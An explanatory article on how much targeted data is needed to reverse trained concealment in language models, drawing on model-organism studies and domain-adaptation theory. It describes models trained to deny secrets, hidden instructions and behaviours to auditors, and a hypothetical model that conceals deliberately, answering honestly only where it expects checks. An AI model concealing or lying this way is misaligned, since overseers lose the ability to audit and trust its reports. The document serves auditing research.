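# How much targeted data is needed to reverse trained concealment in a new domain

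## What does it mean to reverse trained concealment in a new domain?

Trained concealment is a language model's tendency, learned in training, to deny, distort or withhold something it knows or does. For instance, a model may follow a hidden instruction and tell any user who asks that it has no such instruction. Auditors, who check models for unwanted behaviour, learn a good deal by asking a model about itself, and concealment makes the answers unreliable.

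Developers usually reverse trained concealment by training the model further on examples of honest answers. But they can only write honest answers about facts they already know, and the facts of most interest are the ones nobody has found yet. Reversal is therefore useful to the extent that honesty spreads to subjects outside the training examples. Sometimes it spreads without any examples from the new subject. When it doesn't, developers can add examples from that subject, and the question is how many they need.

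Suppose a model has learned 100 facts about a company, including its suppliers, its debts, and the name of its next product. The model uses these facts when a task requires them, but denies knowing anything about the company when asked directly. A developer trains it to answer honestly about 20 of the facts and then tests it on the other 80.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers first set by training the model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *fine-tuning*, describes it as adding task- or domain-specific information to a pre-trained model. Each example typically pairs a prompt with a desired reply, and training shifts the weights to make that reply more probable. Fine-tuning can therefore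 teach a model to deny knowing something, by using "I have no information about that" as the desired reply, or weaken such a denial, by using the true answer instead.

Changing every weight is expensive, so many researchers train a low-rank adapter instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method: freeze the original weights and train only a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

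$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million in the original. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues could cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

### How researchers install concealment

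To test whether a method uncovers a model's hidden facts, researchers need to know those facts already. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known hidden fact or behaviour, much as biologists breed flies with a known mutation. A team at the AI company Anthropic argued for such models in *Model organisms of misalignment* (2023). At the time there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about AI systems that trick their operators, and the team proposed building small examples of this failure and testing remedies on them.

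In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping models, which are clear examples of trained concealment. The first plays a guessing game about a secret word such as "gold". It gives hints and comments on guesses but never says the word. The second behaves as though it knows the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron "someone with my characteristics" needs, the version trained on a female user answers 18 mg a day, the figure for most women under 50, while the male version answers 8 mg. When asked for the user's gender, both versions reply that they cannot determine it. The third receives a hidden instruction in its prompt, such as to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction is written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits that looks meaningless to a human reader. The model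 follows the instruction but refuses to reveal what the string means.

All three were trained with low-rank adapters, each on a mix of examples that teach the model a secret and examples that teach it to keep that secret.

| Concealed fact | Base model | Samples that teach it | Samples that teach denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Gemma 2 9B | 300 | 150 |
| User's gender | Gemma 2 9B | 500 | 225 |
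| Hidden instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | 43,092 | 5,000 |

The secret word never appears in the training conversations, and the gender data contain no explicit statement of the user's gender, so the model has to infer each secret from the pattern of the replies. Of the 225 denials in the gender data, 75 exist only because early versions confused "my gender" with "your gender".

Cywiński and colleagues also added unrelated chat from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and replies, using roughly ten times as much of it as the material that introduced the secret. An earlier draft left this chat out of the word and gender models, and the narrow training left traces in their internal activity that made the secrets unrealistically easy to detect. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) used the same proportions to rebuild the hidden-instruction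 model: 43,000 samples with an instruction, 5,000 denials and 430,000 pieces of unrelated chat. Their version carried out the hidden instruction in 81% of the test prompts that contained one and admitted to it in fewer than 1%.

Cywiński and colleagues tested whether such a model can use information it denies having by setting tasks that require the secret. They asked the word model for a hint about any word it chose, and gave the gender model 400 two-option questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The scores were close to those of an ordinary model with the secret written into its prompt. The researchers also forced some replies to begin with words like "My secret is". A second, smaller model that read the gender models' forced replies could name the right gender about 95% of the time, compared with 50%, the rate expected by chance, from their unforced replies. The same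 method almost always failed to reveal the secret word.

In *Did you lie?*, however, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms from the UK AI Security Institute's perspective as a tester of lie detectors, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they nominally lie about. A model that gives good hints for "gold" may have learned which hints earn approval in training without representing the word at all. The evidence was strongest for the gender models, but further tests suggested that even their belief was less stable than it had looked. Honesty training can reverse concealment only if the model represents the fact it is supposed to be concealing.

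*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) uses a different design, which trains the hidden behaviour and its denial in separate stages. It covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty in geopolitics. The first stage instilled the behaviour with either 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which displayed it, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models still often confessed when asked, so the second stage trained them not to. An automated attacker collected prompts that drew out confessions, another model rewrote the replies to remove the admission, and the researchers trained on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, they also penalised the original confessions directly. The second stage used its own adapter, which the researchers then added to the first. In principle, anyone with the second adapter could subtract it and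 recover the confessing model exactly. An auditor who receives only the combined weights cannot do this and must try to recover that model through further training.

Political censorship in released models is concealment that nobody built as a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied models from Chinese developers, chiefly the Qwen3 family. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models frequently refuse, change the subject or assert falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that they have the knowledge. The paper uses 90 questions and more than 1,500 reference facts to measure how much of this knowledge the models reveal. They presumably learned the facts during general training and learned to suppress them afterwards,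 whereas the secret-keeping models learned the secret and the denial together in one short course of fine-tuning.

### Source domain, target domain and held-out facts

The source domain is the set of subjects and question formats that the plentiful honesty examples come from. The target domain is the new subject area where the model still conceals and the developer wants honesty. For the model with 100 company facts, the target domain is the company, and the source domain could be general-knowledge quizzes.

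Generic honesty data are examples of honest answers or admissions unrelated to the target domain. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2025) proposed a widely copied kind, self-report fine-tuning. In half of the examples in Basani, Tan and Li's reproduction, the assistant answers a factual question wrongly and then admits the error when asked. In the other half, it answers correctly and then stands by the answer. Casademunt and colleagues used a related kind, in which a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) encourages deception and the assistant answers honestly anyway.

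Targeted honesty data are honest answers about some of the concealed facts in the target domain, in this case the 20 company facts in the training set. The remaining 80 are held-out concealed facts, which no training example mentions, and they are the main test of whether concealment has been reversed. If the model states one of the 20 after training, it may be repeating a training example. It cannot have learned the other 80 that way, provided they can't be inferred from the 20. For example, a model trained on the head office's address could infer the country, so the country would not be a valid held-out fact.

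Few existing models allow such a split. The word and gender models each conceal a single fact, so there is nothing left to hold out. The hidden-instruction model is better suited because each new encoded instruction is another fact to disclose, and the censored models conceal hundreds of facts.

### Honesty and accuracy

Whether an answer is honest depends on what the model believes, which may not be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the model's statement $S$, its belief $B$ and the truth $T$. The model is accurate when $B = T$. It lies when it makes a statement $S \neq B$ with the intent that someone accept $S$ as true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60), so a gain in one is poor evidence of a gain in the other.

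Suppose the model learned that the company's revenue is €40 million, while the accounts show €50 million. If it answers "€40 million", the answer is inaccurate but honest, because it reports what the model learned, and so it counts as a successful reversal. Honesty is harder to judge with the censored models, since Casademunt and colleagues had to take their reference facts from a different, uncensored model. If a censored model leaves a fact out of its answer, it may be suppressing the fact or may never have learned it.

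Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and they measure it by asking neutral questions. This works poorly for trained concealment because the neutral question itself triggers the denial. Researchers therefore check the secret-keeping models indirectly, by looking for the fact in how the models carry out a task.

### Disclosure, erasure and false confession

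Honesty training can change the model's behaviour on a held-out fact in ways that look similar on the surface. The desired result is disclosure, where the model still has the fact and now states it correctly when asked. In erasure, the model loses the fact during the further training. It no longer uses the supplier's name in any task, and its claim to know nothing about the supplier, which used to be a lie, is now true. In a false confession, the model admits to a lie it did not tell, or to a goal or instruction it does not have.

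The risk of mistaking a false confession for a real one depends on the question. An invented answer to "Who is the company's largest supplier?" can be checked and rejected, but a yes to "Are you hiding anything?" proves little. In their online summary of *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues report a false-confession rate of 17–27% when they asked Llama 3.3 70B, the base of many model organisms, yes/no questions about hidden goals and concealment. The model had not yet been trained to conceal or confess anything. Erasure and false confession can also occur together, as Basani, Tan and Li found when their model stopped following its hidden instructions and began admitting to them.

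The disclosure rate is the share of held-out concealed facts that the model states correctly when asked. If, after training, the model states 50 of the 80 company facts, has lost 20 and still denies 10, the disclosure rate is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Leaving the lost facts out of the count would raise the rate to 83%, making the training look more successful because it had destroyed facts.

### The number in question

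Write $D(n, m)$ for the disclosure rate on held-out facts after training on $n$ targeted examples and $m$ generic ones, and let $\tau$ be the level that the developer wants to reach. The quantity of interest is

$$n^*(\tau, m) = \min\{\, n : D(n, m) \geq \tau \,\},$$

the smallest number of targeted examples that reaches the chosen level, given the generic honesty data already used. For the company and a level of 90%, it is the number of examples after which the model states at least 72 of the 80 held-out facts. If generic data alone get it there, $n^*$ is zero. If the training erases more than eight of the 80 facts along the way, no number of targeted examples will do, because the examples do not contain the missing facts.

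The number is less precise than the formula suggests. With 80 test facts, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with an underlying rate of about 81% to 95%, and training on a different 20 facts could change the result again. The number also depends on whether we count examples or facts. A developer who phrases each of 20 facts in ten ways has 200 training examples but only had to find out 20 things about the company, and finding them out is likely to take the most work.

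## What does learning theory say about the number of target examples?

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs before its rule works on new cases. Domain adaptation is the part that covers learners with plenty of examples from a source domain but few or none from the target domain, where they must work. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one group of users' email that must work for someone else. The results are mostly upper bounds, which guarantee that the error stays below some value, and lower bounds, which show that no method can always succeed with fewer than a certain number of examples.

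To apply these results to concealment, we can treat disclosure as a yes/no decision. Given a question, a rule decides whether the reply states the relevant fact or denies knowing it. The right decision is to state the fact if the model knows it and to admit ignorance otherwise. A rule's error is the share of questions it gets wrong. If the model still knows all the held-out facts, the error on questions about them is one minus the disclosure rate. On questions about things the model doesn't know or hasn't done, an error is a made-up answer or a false confession.

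### The bound for honesty training on other subjects

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Take a fixed class of rules that training could produce. For every rule $h$ in the class,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \lambda,$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is the error in the target domain, $\varepsilon_S$ the error in the source domain, $\Delta$ the divergence between the domains, and $\lambda$ the combined error of the best single rule for both.

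For the model with 100 company facts, the source error is the share of general-knowledge questions that the model still answers dishonestly after training. A developer can easily measure this error and usually reduce it to nearly zero.

The divergence compares pairs of rules. Any two rules $h$ and $h'$ disagree on some share of source questions and on some share of target questions, and $\Delta$ is twice the largest gap between those shares:

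$$\Delta = 2 \sup_{h,h'} \left| \Pr_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr_T[h \neq h'] \right|.$$

$\Delta$ runs from 0 to 2. A difference between the domains increases it only if that difference changes how often some pair of rules disagrees. Trivia questions and company questions use different words, but if no rule in the class depends on those words, they add nothing to $\Delta$. If the class contains both "be honest about everything" and "be honest about everything except the company", the two rules agree on every trivia question and disagree on every company question the model could answer. If it could answer all of them, $\Delta$ is 2, so the $\Delta/2$ term in the bound is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

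The last term, $\lambda$, is small only if one rule of honest reporting fits both domains. "State what you know when asked directly" would fit both trivia and company facts. But suppose the source examples also teach the model to keep confidential instructions private, while the developer wants it to disclose hidden instructions in the target domain. A rule that treats all instructions alike must then fail in one of the domains. A more flexible class of rules would include one that treats them differently, which lowers $\lambda$, but the added flexibility tends to raise $\Delta$. In *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013) measure differences in the inputs separately from differences in the right answers.

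To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best single rule for both domains. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most $\Delta/2$ higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Suppose the source error is 0.02, half the divergence is 0.20 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The target error is then at most 0.27, so on average the model would still deny at most about 22 of the 80 held-out company facts. More trivia examples could remove the 0.02 but would not change the other 0.25.

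A developer can estimate the divergence without writing any honest answers, because it depends only on the questions. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier separates them, the larger the divergence. Estimating $\lambda$, however, requires correct answers in the target domain. They point out that a developer with enough of these answers to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source rule.

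### The threshold for target data alone

The second result covers training on both kinds of example. Suppose a developer has $n$ targeted and $m$ generic examples and minimises a weighted error: $\alpha$ times the error on the targeted examples plus $1-\alpha$ times the error on the generic ones. Let $d$ be the complexity of the rule class, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. One-sided cut-offs on a line have $d = 1$, and linear rules over 1,600 features have $d = 1{,}601$. Write $A = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \lambda$ for the total distance between the domains. Given enough unlabelled questions to measure $\Delta$ accurately, the trained rule $\hat h$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

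$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h) \leq \varepsilon_T(h_T^*) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}}\,\sqrt{2d\ln(2(n+m+1)) + 2\ln\frac{8}{\delta}} + 2(1-\alpha)A,$$

where $h_T^*$ is the best rule for the target domain. The middle term is the price of having few examples, and the last is the price of relying on examples from the wrong domain.

To find the best weight, Ben-David and colleagues drop the constants and the logarithms. The extra error, beyond that of the best target rule, becomes roughly

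$$f(\alpha) = 2\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{n} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{m}} + 2(1-\alpha)A.$$

With unlimited generic data, the term in $m$ vanishes and this simplifies to $2\alpha\sqrt{d/n} + 2(1-\alpha)A$, a straight line in $\alpha$. It runs from $2A$, for generic data alone, to $2\sqrt{d/n}$, for targeted data alone. Targeted data alone are therefore the best choice once $\sqrt{d/n} \leq A$, which means

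$$n \geq \frac{d}{A^2}.$$

The threshold is the same when generic data are limited, because the slope of $f$ at $\alpha = 1$ is $2\sqrt{d/n} - 2A$ for every $m$.

With $A = 0.25$, the threshold is 160 target examples for $d = 10$ and 16,000 for $d = 1{,}000$. It is proportional to the complexity of the rules, $d$, and inversely proportional to the square of the distance, $A$, so doubling $A$ cuts it to a quarter. When the source is very different from the target, source examples therefore stop being useful after fewer target examples.

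The dropped terms are large, however. With the theorem's own constants, the threshold is

$$n \geq \frac{8\left[d\ln(2(n+m+1)) + \ln(8/\delta)\right]}{A^2}.$$

For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 total training examples, that comes to about 16,300 targeted examples instead of 160. For $d = 1{,}000$ and two million total examples, it is about 1.9 million instead of 16,000. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually loose, so the larger numbers are no better as forecasts than the smaller ones. The formula does reliably show how the threshold scales.

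The guarantee can still be poor at the threshold, the point where generic examples stop improving it. With $A = 0.25$ and 160 targeted examples, the simplified bound allows an error 50 percentage points above that of the best rule. (It allows $2A$ instead of $A$ because it doesn't assume that the developer has measured a low source error.) The threshold is also different from $n^*$, the number of targeted examples that reaches a chosen disclosure rate. Guaranteeing an error within 10 points of the best rule from targeted data alone requires $2\sqrt{d/n} \leq 0.1$, or $n \geq 400d$. That is 4,000 examples for $d = 10$, even with the constants dropped.

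Below the threshold, a small targeted set barely changes the guarantee. With 20 targeted examples, 10,000 generic ones, $d = 10$ and $A = 0.25$, the best weight on the targeted set is about 1.9%, so each targeted example should count almost ten times as much as a generic one. Even so, the simplified bound falls only from 56.3 to 55.8 percentage points.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as the sources. They used linear classifiers with the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs as features. With $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, values chosen to resemble this set-up, the threshold is about 3,130 target reviews. The experiment had far too little data for the bound to give meaningful error values, and for books and DVDs the estimated distance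 alone was above one half, the error of a coin toss. But the bound's curves had the right shape. More distant products gave higher errors, more clothing reviews shifted the best weight towards the target, and the weight that minimised an approximation of the bound also gave a low error in the experiment.

### An exchange rate between source and target examples

The divergence can make transfer look worse than it is, because it takes the worst case over all pairs of rules, including rules that training would quickly discard. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, replace it with a quantity that asks only how well good source rules do in the target. Let $\mathcal{E}_S(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_T(h)$ be the excess errors of a rule, meaning how much worse it does than the best rule in the class for that domain. A number $\rho$ is a transfer exponent if,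 for some constant $C$ and every rule in the class,

$$C \cdot \mathcal{E}_S(h) \geq \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho}.$$

When $C = 1$, a rule with 1% excess error in the source has at most 1% excess error in the target if $\rho = 1$. That limit rises to 10% if $\rho = 2$ and about 32% if $\rho = 4$.

The exponent then determines how much source examples are worth. Suppose the answers are equally noisy in both domains, with a noise parameter $\beta$ that runs from 0 for the hardest problems to 1 for the cleanest. Up to constants and logarithms, the best achievable excess error in the target is

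$$\min\left\{ \left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta)\rho}}, \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta}} \right\}.$$

Ignoring $d$, $m$ source examples are worth about $m^{1/\rho}$ target examples. So 10,000 generic honesty examples are worth about 10,000 targeted ones at $\rho = 1$, but only 100 at $\rho = 2$ and 10 at $\rho = 4$. When $\rho > 1$, each additional generic example also adds less than the one before. At $\rho = 4$, a developer needs sixteen times as many generic examples to match twice as many targeted ones.

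Hanneke and Kpotufe prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method does much better. Because the formula takes a minimum, a learner who knew which dataset was more informative could ignore the other and lose only a constant factor. For concealment, the formula suggests that targeted examples start to matter when their number approaches $m^{1/\rho}$. If $\rho$ is close to 1 and generic data are plentiful, $n^*$ could well be zero.

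One of their examples shows how much the two measures can differ. Each rule is a cut-off on a line, and the right cut-off is 0.5 in both domains. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and target inputs from 0 to 1. Here $\rho = 1$, because source examples near 0.5 locate the cut-off as well as target examples do, although they turn up half as often. Based on the divergence alone, however, a rule learned from the source could keep an error of 25% however much data there is.

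Transfer can also be much easier in one direction than in the other. If the source has few inputs near the cut-off, training on it gives little information about where the cut-off lies, while training on a target with many such inputs would teach the source rule well. A source with unusually many borderline inputs, or unusually clean answers, can instead be more informative per example than the target itself, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call super-transfer. By analogy, trivia questions that a model has no reason to dodge should be less informative than questions where it is close to concealing something.

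All this assumes that the best rule for the source is also a best rule for the target. If it isn't, source data leave a residual error that more source data cannot remove. *Model Zoo* (2021), a paper on continual learning, distinguishes this residual error from the exponent. A large exponent makes source examples inefficient even when the residual error is zero.

The value of $\rho$ is unknown in practice, but Hanneke and Kpotufe give a procedure for buying examples that works without it. The learner spends equal amounts on source and target examples, doubles the amounts each round, and stops as soon as either set is sufficient. To check the source set, it takes all the rules that fit the source examples about equally well and measures how much they disagree on unlabelled target inputs. If they hardly disagree, the learner can stop. The total cost is close to that of buying only the more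 economical kind of example from the start. For the company model, "honest about everything" and "honest except about the company" both fit the trivia data but disagree on every company question, so the procedure would keep buying company facts.

### When source examples cannot help

That pair of rules is the central difficulty in transferring honesty. The rule with the exception has no excess error in the source but a large excess error in the target, so no finite $\rho$ satisfies the definition. A million trivia examples would help no more than ten, because both rules score the same on all of them. Which rule the model learns depends only on the training method and the model's starting point.

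Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, collect impossibility theorems that don't depend on any particular bound. They apply to learners that see source answers but only unlabelled target inputs. Even if the correct answer to any given input is the same in both domains, neither a small $\lambda$ nor a small divergence is enough on its own for success. In some cases the learner can do no better than chance on the target. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, conclude that each adaptation method they review for this setting relies on some assumption about how the domains are related, so each fails on some problems.

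According to *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017), adaptation should be achievable if the correct answers don't change between domains and the source gives enough weight to every region of inputs that the target uses. Honesty training on unrelated subjects fails the second condition, called coverage, because it deliberately excludes questions about the company.

A few targeted examples can settle what any number of generic ones leaves open. If the only candidates are "honest about everything" and "honest except about the company", a single honest answer about the company rules out the exception. In general, suppose $K$ rules fit the generic data perfectly, one of them is also right on every company question, and the developer picks company facts at random. A wrong rule that errs on a share $e$ of the company questions gets $n$ examples right by luck with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is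 at most $\exp(-en)$. The chance that any wrong rule with an error of at least $e$ survives is therefore at most $K\exp(-en)$, and this drops to $\delta$ once

$$n \geq \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{e}.$$

With $K = 1{,}000$ surviving rules, $e = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 100 targeted examples are enough. With a million surviving rules it would take about 170, so generic data that cut the list from a million to a thousand reduce the number of targeted examples needed by only about 70.

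The share $e$ matters far more. A single example contradicts a rule that denies every company fact, but many examples can be consistent with a rule that hides only the company's debts. If debts make up a tenth of the facts, a developer needs 29 randomly chosen facts for a 95% chance of including at least one about debts. Selective concealment should therefore take many more targeted examples to reverse than blanket denial.

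### Domains chosen by an adversary

Unlike the results so far, which take the domains as given, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) let an adversary choose them in *Rural Readiness*. Their motivating example is a diagnostic tool that learns from patients at well-funded hospitals and then has to work in rural clinics. They assume that some rule has an error of at most $a$ at each of $k$ hospitals, but they assume nothing about how the clinic resembles the hospitals. An absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the hospitals could all be alike and the clinic different.

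They therefore ask for a relative guarantee. The source data eliminate every rule whose error exceeds some level $b$, higher than $a$, at any of the hospitals. In the target, the learner must then do no more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the worst of the remaining rules. Up to logarithms, the number of source examples this takes in the worst case is

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2} \cdot k\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

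One might expect some labelled examples from the clinic to reduce this number. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, they don't. The requirement for source data stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of target examples reaches the order of

$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

and by then the learner could succeed with the target examples alone. If the rules that pass the source test make no errors in the target, the divisor is $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. For $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, these expressions come to roughly 100,000 and 10,000 examples, before constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

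The proof uses a large set of decoy rules. Each decoy does badly in exactly one source domain and well in all the others, so the learner must sample every source to eliminate every decoy. Such a decoy closely resembles a model that is honest on every subject but one. Target examples eliminate decoys slowly, because a decoy may differ from the good rule on only a small share of target inputs.

A small targeted set can still be useful. The theorem shows that for some rule classes and some domains, it doesn't reduce the need for source data. In the company example, one targeted example was enough to decide between two candidate rules. The two results differ in how many wrong rules remain possible and how hard those rules are to detect. Dwork and colleagues also find that the factor $k$ disappears if the learner only has to compete with rules that do well on, say, 99% of the sources. This is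 relevant to whether training on many known hidden behaviours can replace data about an unknown one.

### How well the theory fits a model that conceals

Several of the assumptions fail for language models. Ben-David and colleagues assume that every example is an independent random draw from its domain. Rephrasings of one fact are not independent, so $n$ should probably be closer to the number of distinct facts than to the number of examples. The choice of facts is a bigger problem, because the facts a developer has already found are likely to be less carefully hidden. The targeted examples then come from a domain between the source and the real target, and part of the distance $A$ remains even when $\alpha = 1$.

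The theory also assumes that the right answers stay fixed while the rule changes, but fine-tuning can change both. If fine-tuning erases a fact from the model, "I don't know" becomes the right answer, so a lost fact would count as a success under the error measure in these bounds.

Suppose $d$ is about equal to the number of trainable weights, which is a rough guess and probably too low for deep networks. For the rank-16 adapter with 131,000 weights and $A = 0.25$, the threshold $d/A^2$ would be about 2.1 million targeted examples. The simplified guarantee for targeted data alone, $2\sqrt{d/n}$, would stay above 100% until $n$ passed 524,000. Yet Cywiński and colleagues needed only 150 samples to teach a model to deny its secret word. That experiment involved only a single fact, but the gap is too wide for the weight count to be the right measure of complexity. The next section discusses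 why the effective $d$ may be small. *Help Me Help You* (2024), a later paper on combining source and target data, notes a related limitation of its bounds, which don't capture how learning can become easier when two tasks share an underlying representation.

The divergence term is a separate problem. A language model can easily recognise that a question is about the company, since the question usually contains the company's name. If the model's class of possible rules includes one that makes an exception for that name, $\Delta$ is close to 2, and the bound gives no guarantee that honesty training on other subjects will carry over to questions about the company. This would be true even if $d$ were only 10.

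Whether a real model will adopt such an exception depends partly on why it conceals. A model organism that learned to deny a few facts has a habit, which training on other subjects may weaken as a whole. A model that conceals on purpose, to protect some goal, could answer honestly wherever it expects training or a check and keep concealing elsewhere. It would then be deliberately following the rule with the exception, which is the worst case that adaptation theory normally assumes only as a precaution. Such a model may even be harder to deal with than the adversary in Dwork and colleagues' proof, because that adversary fixes the target before the learner draws any examples, while the model could adjust its exceptions to the examples it gets.

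So the numbers from these formulas should carry little weight. The shape of the predictions is more useful, as it was for the Amazon reviews, and experiments can test it. If a model has learned an exception for the target domain, its disclosure rate should level off as generic examples are added, at a lower level when the source domains are more distant. If the rate keeps climbing to near 100%, the model has probably learned honesty as one rule, and the worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for it. Where the rate levels off, the first few targeted examples should help a lot against blanket denial and much less against a model that hides only a small part of what it knows. The hardest cases should be those in which the facts a developer can find differ systematically from the ones still hidden, because even a large targeted set would then sample the wrong questions.

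## Why might a few examples be enough for a large model?

A large language model learns most of what it knows before fine-tuning. Eliciting knowledge or a skill the model already has can take far fewer fine-tuning examples than teaching it something new, because the examples only have to change when the model uses the knowledge or skill, not supply it. Reversing trained concealment should be a case of elicitation, provided the model still has the concealed facts.

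Teaching a model new facts can take far more information than teaching it to state facts it already knows. If a company's largest supplier could be any of a million firms, naming it takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. Teaching a model 80 unrelated facts of this kind therefore takes roughly 1,600 bits, and the training examples must contain all 80 facts. A model that already knows them only has to learn to state them, which might take only a few bits, and the examples need not mention any of the facts. This is why generic honesty data can work. The data that Casademunt and colleagues used contained none of the censored facts, yet the share of reference facts that one Qwen model revealed over ten answers per question rose from 26% to 73%.

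### Measuring elicitation and teaching

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Ten weights of 32 bits each hold at most 320 bits, about as much as 40 characters of text. That may be enough to select a skill the model already has, but it is hardly enough to store a new one.

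This also suggests why the number of trainable weights was a poor measure of complexity in the bounds from learning theory. If 10 to 10,000 adjustable numbers account for most of the effect of training, the threshold $d/A^2$ for a distance of 0.25 falls from about 2.1 million targeted examples to between 160 and 160,000. That range is wide, and the study measured ability at tasks, not honesty. But model size no longer determines the estimate, because the same S-shaped curve related trainable weights to performance across model sizes and families.

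To measure how much a model learns from its examples, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from surprise. If a model gives the desired answer a probability $p$, its surprise at that answer is $-\log_2 p$ bits. They record the surprise at each example just before training on it, add up these values, and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

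$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ of a model trained on the first $i-1$ examples, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the fully trained model's average loss on unseen examples. The result, called the excess description length (EDL), is the amount of information the model learned from the training examples and can use on new ones.

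Suppose a model conceals 100 facts through a single habit of denial and initially gives each honest answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 10 bits of surprise. Training on one honest example raises that probability to one half for all the facts, and it stays there. The first example therefore contributes 10 bits and each of the next 19 contributes 1 bit, for a total of 29 bits over 20 examples. The finished model would need 20 bits for 20 new examples, so the EDL is 9 bits, all from the first example.

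If a model never learned the facts, each answer has a surprisal of 10 bits, and training on one fact does not help predict the next. The total for 20 facts is 200 bits, and 20 new facts would add another 200. The EDL is therefore zero, even though the model may have memorised all 20 answers. Donoway and colleagues also find an EDL of zero for random labels. Honesty training can therefore elicit properly held-out facts only if the model has already learned them.

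Skills are different, because examples of multiplication can teach a model to multiply numbers it has not seen. For skills, Donoway and colleagues find that the EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, as each further example adds less. In teaching, it rises at first, because the model has to see several parts of the skill before any of them help with new cases. In a causal test, they taught models a related skill in advance, such as multiplication, which turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The task itself had not changed, so the reduction came from what the models already knew.

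*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. It finds that a few bits in a single example often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

One example can teach a model a lot if it rules out many possibilities at once. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that considers several possible rules and sees an example that fits only one of them. With 1,000 equally likely rules, that example removes about 10 bits of uncertainty. One honest answer can similarly rule out blanket denial, but not a rule that still hides some subjects, so its effect depends on how the model has divided its concealment among subjects.

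### One switch or many

As a toy example, suppose the model has several switches, each controlling a group of facts. The model denies every fact in a group while that group's switch is closed, and states them all once it is open.

If a single switch controls all of the model's concealment, one effective example turns it off and the model reveals every held-out fact. Some examples might fail because the habit of denial is strong. If each example independently has a 10% chance of turning off the switch, 29 examples give about a 95% chance that at least one works.

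Now suppose there are $G$ independent switches for groups of equal size, and each training example concerns a randomly chosen fact and opens the switch for its group. An example misses any particular switch with probability $1 - 1/G$. After $n$ examples, the expected share of switches still closed is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)^n \approx e^{-n/G}.$$

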